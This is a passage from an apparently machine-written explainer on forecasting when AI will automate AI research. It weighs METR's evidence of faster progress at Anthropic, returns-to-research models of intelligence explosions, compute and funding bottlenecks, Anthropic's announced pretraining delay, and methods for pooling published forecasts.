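The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests a more specific alternative explanation. Anthropic's jump may be the gain OpenAI got from reinforcement learning in 2024, arriving later. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time leading companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so if Anthropic missed most of that gain until late 2025, its baseline would be unusually slow, and catching up would make its progress look about twice as fast without any help from AI. The 90% speedup across the field is also the same size as the one METR measured at Anthropic.

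This would also explain why the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers, because the baseline then includes their gains from reinforcement learning. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period at Anthropic as one reason its estimate could be too high.

On the other hand, Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the acceleration began, and for a time it had the longest time horizon METR had measured. So nostalgebraist's explanation works only if most of the gain came from a later and much larger expansion of reinforcement learning. METR saw the internal Anthropic data needed to test this explanation, on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each domain, and still guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't tell how strongly the data supported that guess.

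The next year should help show whether Anthropic has been catching up, because its progress would then slow once it had caught up. If Anthropic's index keeps rising at its present rate through 2027 while growth in reinforcement learning slows, nostalgebraist's explanation will look much worse. If Anthropic instead falls back to the pace of other developers, METR's 80% figure will look much worse.

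AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research substantially, and an uplift of 2 to 5 fits the evidence above better than one of 10. Extra experiments, hiring and late gains from reinforcement learning could each explain part of the doubling, and they could lower Cotra's figure a lot without any of them being large. The main reason for a higher estimate is that METR saw much more than it could publish.

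### What METR would have found before a plateau

Most of what METR found in October 2026 is compatible with LLMs plateauing. They could become superb at work that a program can check, yet never learn to choose experiments well enough to run a company's research.

| Finding | If LLMs will take over AI research | If LLMs will plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on checkable tasks has doubled | Likely | Also likely, since training works best on these tasks |
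| AI causes most of the speed-up | Likely | Fairly likely, if it makes experiments much quicker to write |
| Staff feel many times faster | Likely | About as likely |
| AI leads a growing share of research | Likely | Likely at first, while easy work remains |
| No bottleneck in sight for the next year | Likely | Somewhat less likely, but the missing ability may not matter until later |
| Early signs of autonomous work on the core of training | Likely | Less likely, though promising signs often lead nowhere |

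The first finding, doubled progress on well-specified tasks, has attracted the most attention but is among the least useful for telling the two possibilities apart. Lambert would expect roughly this result from superhuman engineers who still need people's ideas. The doubling also fits Epoch AI's finding that earlier accelerations were concentrated in programming and mathematics.

The findings do count against stronger forms of scepticism. Anyone who thought that LLMs were barely useful for research, or that their progress would stall in 2026, should have given METR's result a low probability. The findings also count more against a plateau caused by a shortage of chips or money than against one caused by a missing ability. If better algorithms let a company do more with each chip, it is less likely to run out of either before its models are good enough. But if no affordable LLM can acquire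 the necessary judgement, faster research on LLMs only gets the company to that limit sooner.

For the same reason, METR's report should change a forecast for the end of 2027 more than a belief about whether LLMs can ever automate AI research. Faster progress means automation arrives sooner if LLMs can achieve it, but early 2027 may look much the same even if they can't.

METR's statement that AI cannot yet make highly significant autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training is therefore the most important one to track. If a later assessment found that AI had chosen, run and correctly interpreted a series of experiments that substantially improved a frontier model, with no help from researchers, that would be much harder for someone who expects a plateau to explain than another doubling of the index.

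## Judging whether faster research will keep getting faster

METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That could be a one-time speedup or the first of many. AI that is better at research helps produce even better AI, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger.

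### The race between better researchers and harder ideas

Economists express the balance as r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time cumulative research effort doubles. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and code. Its quality has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of equal skill. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, so if r were 0.5, that total would have to quadruple for software quality to double once.

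Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. The time between doublings then follows in four steps.

1. Each software doubling multiplies the cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). If r is 1.2, that is 1.78.
2. The effort added in each round grows by the same factor. With totals of 1, 1.78 and 3.17, for example, the additions are 0.78 and 1.39, and 1.39 is 1.78 times 0.78.
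3. After each doubling, the same chips run twice as many researchers, who do twice as much research in a month.
4. Dividing the growth in the work by the growth in the workforce gives the length of each doubling compared with the last:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work as the one before, but the workforce only doubles, so it takes 1.35 times as long and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays the same.

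The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes six months. Recent doublings took roughly that long, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for all five (a 32-fold gain) |
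|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 20 months | 59 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.8 months | 24 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.6 months | 17 months |

Full automation would also add a huge number of researchers at once, so the first doubling would probably take much less than six months. If it took one month, five doublings would take ten months even with an r of 0.7. Progress could therefore be very fast for a year, even though an r below 1 rules out endless acceleration.

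The derivation assumes fully automated research, so a forecaster can't use r to judge whether LLMs will get that far. It matters more for forecasting what happens after a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists, including how soon TED-AI would follow.

### Current estimates of r

The best-known estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports the central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1.

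Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages of these estimates that the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else slowed it. But the averages also imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, which is odd, because extra researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. If output only doubled, with the same r of about 1.4, the tenfold rise would take about 23 months.

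Chan and colleagues describe other weaknesses in the estimates. Ho and Whitfill measured how efficiently developers train models, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently the models run. They also approximated research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. Finally, they used data from years when computing power was growing fast. Some improvements, such as the transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the apparent return to research may come from having more chips, and r would be lower if the number of chips were fixed.

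Other omissions could make the true r higher. Most estimates leave out gains from post-training and better scaffolding. They also assume that better software is equivalent to adding researchers of the same quality, when a few brilliant researchers may achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not. Given all the evidence, r is somewhat more likely than not to be above 1 in the first months after automation. It can't stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually approach physical limits.

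### How strong the loop is today

Until AI does all the research, there is a weaker version of the loop in which better models make human researchers more productive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this loop must be to keep accelerating without extra people or chips in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

By some estimates, algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples. The return to research is therefore about 1, meaning that doubling research effort roughly doubles algorithmic efficiency. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. To sustain the acceleration, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8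 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual rise seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best Claude model in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high, but even if it were right, uplift would have risen by only 9% per point.

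The writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself, and estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that it would need to be five to ten times stronger. Applying Cunningham and colleagues' threshold to different uplifts over the same 16 points shows how much the result depends on the uplift.

| Uplift over 16 points | Where the figure comes from | Rise per point | How many times stronger the loop must be |
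|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Low end of METR's survey of technical workers | 2% | 7 |
| 2 times | High end of the same survey | 4% | 3.6 |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff, spring 2026 | 9% | 1.8 |
| 10 times | Cotra's derivation from METR's report | 14% | 1.1 |

The lowest uplift gives a result in Naam's range, while Cotra's figure puts the loop almost at the threshold. But Cotra's figure applies to later models, which have gained more than 16 points, so the true rise per point would be lower than 14%. Both rises per point are also averages over more than a year, and the latest points may have added more than the first.

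The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. A fourfold uplift already exceeds that. But the threshold could also be higher than 15%. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of it achieves less, which raises the threshold.

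### Naam's case that no explosion is near

Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and he expects very fast progress compared with almost any other technology. But he doubts that progress will keep accelerating, because he finds diminishing returns at every stage. He cites OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, or about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens.

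The number of experiments is an imperfect measure of useful work, because the agents may have made each experiment better and a shortage of chips may have limited how many were run. But if chips were the limit, that is also a reason to doubt that more AI labour would help much.

*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues that running more agents in parallel mostly lets them solve many problems faster, and helps much less with harder ones. This challenges the third step of the derivation, where twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. If they did only 1.5 times as much, then with an r of 1.2 each doubling would take 1.78 ÷ 1.5, or 1.19, times as long as the last, and progress would slow.

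Naam tested this against experiments with today's agents, though he admits there are fewer such experiments than he would like. Better software would make agents more capable as well as more numerous, which might compensate. His claim in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration has held up only in part. Two months later, METR reported a doubling at Anthropic, but a single doubling with several possible causes does not amount to runaway acceleration.

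Lambert reaches a similar conclusion in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), arguing that AI does help improve itself but that this won't lead to a fast takeoff. Neither argument implies a plateau, because AI research could become fully automated and then continue at a fast but steady pace.

### Why unlimited AI labour might not be enough

A company that automated its research would have far more researchers than it could use well. Chan and colleagues divide the about 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model uses to do a researcher's day of work. This gives 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands of people as researchers. The number of chips available to run experiments would not grow in the same way.

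Suppose a project takes five days of people's work and then five days of computing time (invented figures). Unlimited AI labour could eliminate only the first five days, so research would go at most twice as fast. Under the square-root formula that Cotra used, by contrast, 10,000 times as much labour makes research 100 times as fast, because the formula assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. Both approaches are plausible for small changes in labour, but they give very different answers for large ones.

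Nobody has good enough data to tell whether faster research will keep getting faster. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fits two models to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 and gets conflicting results. According to Chan and colleagues, the evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

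Forethought argues that there are ways around the shortage. Better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips could run more experiments over time. This works if the experiments can stay the same size. But better algorithms also let a company train a more powerful model on the same chips, and if an experiment must be a fixed fraction of that model's size to be informative, it will need as much computing power as before.

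The disagreement therefore depends on how well small experiments predict what will work at full scale. Researchers already extrapolate from very small runs to some extent, and millions of automated researchers might learn to do it much better. They might also find improvements by reasoning alone. A company couldn't free much compute for experiments by cutting its final training runs, though. Epoch AI estimated that these runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so reallocating that share would have increased the compute for experiments by only 11%.

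Parts of the software that AI can't improve could cause a similar stall. If two processes each account for half of a model's training cost and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by at most half. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI could produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stops accelerating.

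### The length of training runs

Training a leading model can take three months or more. A company that waited for each model to finish training before starting the next could complete only about four rounds of the loop a year, however clever its AI researchers were.

Forethought expects more efficient training to shorten training runs. But if efficiency doubles, the company must choose between training an equally capable model in half the time and training a better one in the same time. It could also keep improving one model through post-training instead of training a new one, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

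Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that capabilities can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time for one round of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Otherwise, growth could still be faster than exponential, but without such a date. With an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, for example, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 55 months, which requires rounds to shorten in this way.

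This rules out only the most extreme scenarios. Progress would still be extraordinarily fast with four rounds a year, each bringing a much larger gain than the last. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economics paper's co-authors wrote that they had considered many ways an acceleration could fizzle out. They didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

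### Running short of chips, power, data and money

In practice, the number of chips is far from fixed, and its growth has driven much of the progress so far. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, separate three sources of growth:

| Source | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times |
| Spending on computing hardware | 2.5 times |
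| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times, perhaps up to 6 |

The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Multiplying that by the yearly gain from better algorithms gives about 11-fold growth a year in "effective compute".

Spending can't keep growing this fast for long. At 2.5 times a year, it would rise 39-fold in four years, so a hypothetical annual bill of $500 billion would become almost $20 trillion, more than half of US GDP. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year. A thousandfold increase would then take about four and a half years instead of just under three.

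Algorithmic progress might slow down as well, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms and because some of the best ones help only at large scale.

A shortage of power, data or money could be the first thing to limit progress. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028, although models can generate their own training data in fields where their output can be checked quickly and reliably. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but most of their budgets depend on what investors expect. A widespread belief that LLMs were about to plateau could therefore help cause a slowdown by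 cutting off funding.

These limits should lower the hazard rate of automation in later years. Nobody knows how much effective compute an LLM would need to take over AI research, so any new level might be enough. While effective compute grows 11-fold a year, each year covers a wide range of new levels, and that range will narrow when growth slows. Someone who expects the boom to last until about 2029 should therefore give 2028 a higher hazard rate than 2033, unless they think AI itself will have sped up research enough by 2033 to compensate.

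Success could also postpone the shortages, since better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips. Genewein and colleagues think the growth might continue without serious obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but they consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by then. If the shortages come around 2030, they will have little effect on whether LLMs meet the model question's first deadline, but a much larger effect on whether LLMs that miss it succeed by 2040.

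### Telling the causes of a plateau apart

Progress would look flat on a chart whether the method had failed, the inputs had run short, or people had chosen to slow down. The best way to tell these cases apart is to check whether more computing power still makes models better at the parts of research they can't yet do.

| Cause | What a forecaster would see | What could end it | Result under the model question |
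|---|---|---|---|
| The method | Much larger training runs bring little improvement in research judgement or other missing abilities | A new method | Plateau, unless another method succeeds |
| The inputs | Larger runs still help, but companies can't afford them | Cheaper chips, more power, more revenue | Late, if LLMs get there by 2040 |
| A choice | Companies could train better models but hold back | A change of policy, or a rival that carries on | Slowdown, if it is large enough |

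The causes can overlap. If an ability improved only slightly with each tenfold increase in computing power, a sceptic could blame the method, while an optimist could blame the price of chips. The model question avoids that dispute because its answer depends only on whether an LLM-based system succeeds by 2040. Cancelled data centres are also hard to classify, because a town's decision to reject one can leave a company short of computing power, which could be counted as either a choice or a shortage.

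### A deliberate slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November that the company had chosen to delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted first to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

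He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the delay will barely affect when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median effect of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The two views are compatible, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead without holding back the technology.

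The effect is so small because only the pre-training run stops. Researchers can keep improving algorithms and testing ideas, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one it replaces. However, a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, so it is giving up more than the six weeks.

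A short wait before using each new model can add up to a longer delay, because it lengthens every cycle in which one model helps develop the next. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

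Amodei also proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that if this requirement began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay a SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

None of these measures comes close to the model question's threshold for a slowdown, which has to affect at least three leading companies. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so governments would probably have to impose a slowdown on that scale. Small delays matter most for forecasts with early deadlines. A two-month delay that moved a SAR from November 2027 to January 2028 would change the answer to the 2027 version of the question but not to the 2030 one.

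## Using other people's forecasts

Many people have published forecasts on these questions. Comparing your own forecast with theirs can reveal a mistake or something you didn't know. But two forecasts are comparable only if they refer to the same event, deadline and conditions. Forecasters who agree may also have relied on the same report, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

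### What people have predicted

The table lists forecasts made between August 2025 and November 2026. The first two come from a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey compared AI forecasting experts with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events in general.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Deadline | Probability | Conditions |
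|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight experts, METR pilot, August 2025 | Two years of progress at three times the 2018–2024 pace | End of 2028 | 20% | None |
| Ten superforecasters, same pilot | Same | End of 2028 | 8% | None |
| Greenblatt for Redwood Research, before February 2026 | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 | About 15% | No aggressive policy to slow AI |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Full automation | End of 2028 | 26% | Same |
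| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | "Parity" in AI research | End of 2028 | 30% | Same |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could plausibly build its own successor | End of 2028 | 60% or more | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | End of 2027 | "Likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | End of 2027 | 35% to 65% | Same |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | None stated |
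| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | 2030 | Expects it | None stated |

The forecasts for the end of 2028 run from 8% to 60%, partly because they are about different events. Greenblatt counts research as fully automated when firing every human researcher would slow it by only about 5%. Parity is easier to reach, because it only requires that a company would lose less by firing its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. That makes it similar to SAR. Clark's milestone is probably easier still. The pilot's question was about the pace of progress, which could triple before AI research is fully automated and might not triple even after it is.

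The date of a forecast also matters. Greenblatt's probability nearly doubled in early 2026, after two rounds of new models beat expectations and agents completed some very large software projects. This change came months before METR's report on Anthropic, so 26% may no longer be Greenblatt's view. Greenblatt also called the numbers unstable, having moved towards later dates in the week before publishing them.

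Some forecasters give a median instead, the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Greenblatt's median for parity was early 2031, and Cotra's for a similar milestone was early 2030. Subtracting one median from another is a poor way to estimate the time between two milestones. Greenblatt's medians for parity and TED-AI were about three and a half years apart, but Greenblatt expected the step from parity to TED-AI to take about 1.75 years if parity came before 2035. The medians are further apart because each step has some chance of taking very long, and these chances together push the later median back.

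### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

The AI Futures Project had revised its forecasts several times before November. In its *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, AI automates all coding and then reaches superintelligence, both within 2027. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%.

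Meanwhile, the group's timelines were getting shorter. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, and he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. He estimated then that horizons were doubling every four months, so this cut alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

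In August the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. It subtracts one from the speedup factor and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling, so a speedup of 1.5 times would become 2, then 3, then 5. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

Less than three months later, METR published its report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. A speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's. They then estimated in six ways when a SAR would arrive.

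| What the method does | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extends the recent rate of progress in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extends the uplift that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extends Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extends the growth in how much each point on the capabilities index adds to uplift | July or December 2027 |
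| Uses a simple model by Tom Davidson, in which AI software can keep accelerating its own improvement | Some time in 2027 |
| Keeps only the runs of the existing model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which could make their dates too late. The second also relies on what staff say about their own productivity, which could make its date too early. The fourth gives December if those reports are accurate. If AI contributed almost nothing a year ago, the whole speed-up must have happened within a year, and the fourth method gives July instead.

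The last method gives the earliest date because, in most of the runs that match METR's estimate, AI was already good at research judgement. In the middle run, AI had the judgement of a median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents kept abandoning their best ideas too early, although those agents used an older public model. The date moved later when the group kept only runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May.

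Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they are far from independent. Several use Anthropic's data or METR's analysis of it, so if those figures overstate what AI contributed, most of the dates will be too early. Each method also requires someone to decide what level of ability or uplift counts as a SAR.

### What a surprise should do to trust in a model

A model deserves less trust after an event to which it assigned a probability below 4%. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster was 80% confident in the August model and thought a speed-up this large had a 20% chance if the model was missing something important. The odds in the model's favour were 4 to 1 before the speed-up. The speed-up was at least five times as likely if the model was missing something as if it was right, so the odds fall to 4 to 5 or lower, and the forecaster's confidence falls to 44% at most.

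The filtered version solves this problem if the model has the right structure and only its settings were wrong. But if Anthropic sped up because of something the model leaves out, such as a late gain from reinforcement learning, the remaining runs match METR's estimate for the wrong reason and may be badly wrong about 2027. The group looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. A forecaster who used the August model should therefore move to earlier dates and widen the range on both sides.

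The model may also have been right and the measurement wrong. Suppose a forecaster trusted the model's 4% completely, and thought METR would report a speed-up this large 90% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't (invented figures again). After reading the report, the forecaster should put the chance that the speed-up was real at only 27%. By taking 1.7 as the true figure, Lifland and colleagues trusted METR much more than their own model. That is reasonable, since METR saw the company's data, but METR would not have been surprised if the overall acceleration was only 1.3-fold.

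### What surveys and panels add

Experts and superforecasters in the pilot estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that better post-training was the most likely source of such a speed-up, and that a much faster build-up of chips was unlikely.

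The forecasters also said how their answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. So most of the gap between the groups came from disagreeing about what AI would be able to do, rather than about what would follow if it could. Both groups expected their forecasts to change little if AI beat people at RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

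The pilot had only 18 participants, so it can't show what experts in general believe. On some questions their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and some participants may have understood the definitions differently. They also answered before most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

Interviews give a better idea of why researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

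Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be the harder part. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell which were bad. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. The answers are a useful list of reasons, but the counts don't provide a probability. The interviewers didn't choose people at random, and they used Claude to sort some of the answers into categories.

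The results of larger surveys depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The AI Futures Project notes that AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median date for human-level AI of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Their answers also changed a lot depending on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability. By contrast, a combination of forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance by 2030.

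The past 18 months suggest that most groups have underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics in about 2054. Claude helped to settle one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, less than two years after the survey. Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. Models had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and they reached 94% in September 2026.

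This is a good reason to raise the superforecasters' 8%, but not by a fixed multiple. The largest errors were about mathematics and programming, where models learn fastest. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. A forecaster who underestimated progress on FrontierMath might not be underestimating how soon AI will run a company's research without people.

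### How to pool forecasts

There are two common ways to combine forecasts of the same event. The simple average adds up the probabilities and divides by how many there are. Odds-averaging converts each probability to odds first and takes their geometric mean:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

Forecasts of 30% and 60% correspond to odds of 3 to 7 and 3 to 2, or 0.43 and 1.5. Multiplying these gives 0.64, and the square root is 0.80. Converting back to a probability gives 0.80 ÷ 1.80, or about 45%, which is almost the same as the simple average.

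The methods differ much more when somebody gives a very low or very high probability. The 5% and 1% in this table are illustrations.

| Forecasts | Simple average | Odds-averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 45% | 45% |
| 30%, 60% and 5% | 32% | 24% |
| 30%, 60% and 1% | 30% | 16% |

When the sceptic moves from 5% to 1%, the simple average barely changes, although the sceptic now thinks the event is about five times less likely. Odds-averaging gives this change more weight, which is an advantage if the sceptic has good reasons for being so confident and a weakness if the 1% just meant "very unlikely". A forecast of "never", such as Harry Collins's for AI that has no contact with practising scientists, causes a worse problem, because entering it as 0% makes the pooled odds zero whatever everyone else thinks. It is better to ask the forecaster for the highest probability they would accept,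 or to leave them out of the pool and consider their argument separately.

The 30% above is Greenblatt's forecast for parity, while the 60% is Clark's for AI that could build its own successor, so pooling them directly treats two events as one. Suppose that every system that reached parity could also build its successor, and that if AI can build its successor by the deadline, there is a 75% chance (an invented figure) that it also reaches parity by then. Clark's 60% then implies 45% for parity, and pooling that with Greenblatt's 30% gives 37%.

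Conditional forecasts also need to be converted into unconditional ones. For example, a reader might interpret "likely" in Lifland and colleagues' forecast as a 60% chance of a SAR in 2027, assuming no major slowdown. If the reader thinks a slowdown has a 10% chance and would cut the probability of a SAR in 2027 to 10%, the unconditional forecast is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10%, or 55%.

### When forecasters share the same evidence

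Agreement between forecasters is strong evidence only if they reached it separately. Suppose two forecasters both start at 40%, and each moves to 60% after learning a fact the other doesn't know. Each fact multiplied the odds by 2.25, so someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds by 2.25 twice and reach 77%. But if both forecasters moved because they had read METR's report, someone who has also read it has no reason to go above 60%. Both pooling methods give 60% in either case.

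Much of the change in forecasts in November came from that one report. Davidson took it as strong evidence that full automation of AI research was closer, and moderate evidence that this automation would set off an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz noted that the report had moved many people towards shorter timelines. A forecaster who has already updated on the report shouldn't treat these people's updates as further evidence.

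A flaw in the report's interpretation would therefore affect many forecasts at once. If Anthropic was only getting a late gain from reinforcement learning, as *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) suggests, nearly everyone who moved their forecast to 2027 because of METR's report moved it too far.

Members of one group can also dominate a pool. For illustration, suppose six colleagues who rely on the same forecasting model each give 60%, while two outsiders give 30% and 5%. Taking the geometric mean of all eight forecasters' odds gives 46%, but counting the colleagues as one forecaster gives 24%. The right figure is probably between the two, because colleagues disagree about some things, but it should be much nearer 24% if most of what they know comes from the same model.

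### Who publishes forecasts, and why

Clark co-founded Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares, so he has a financial interest in people believing that AI will soon be very powerful. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) urges similar caution about AI companies' statements in general, and cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who predicts a fully automated research system by 2028. Pachocki also predicted an automated research intern by late 2026. OpenAI says it achieved this in September, but by a looser definition than it used in the spring.

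Company insiders are still worth listening to, because they see models months before anyone else. Todd finds that company leaders have been only a little too optimistic, and that their predictions for the next six months have tended to come true in six to 18 months. Clark's essay is easier to judge than most insiders' forecasts because it relies mainly on public evidence.

Academics have incentives too. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Other interviewees said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies, so academics and company researchers would disagree even if neither workplace changed anyone's mind. People who campaign for a pause also have a reason to publish early dates. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in the same post as their forecast. That is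 a natural response to believing the forecast, but it also gives them a stake in others believing it.

Published forecasts also come from an unusual set of people. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) observes that many people in AI, AI safety and the rationalist and effective altruist communities have settled on the same views, including that AI will automate most AI research within a few years. Many of the forecasters in the table belong to or write for these communities. Researchers who think the subject is silly are less likely to write about it, so published forecasts probably lean towards early dates. The forecasts could still be right, since people who study a question closely may also know more about it.

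### Whether people update in only one direction

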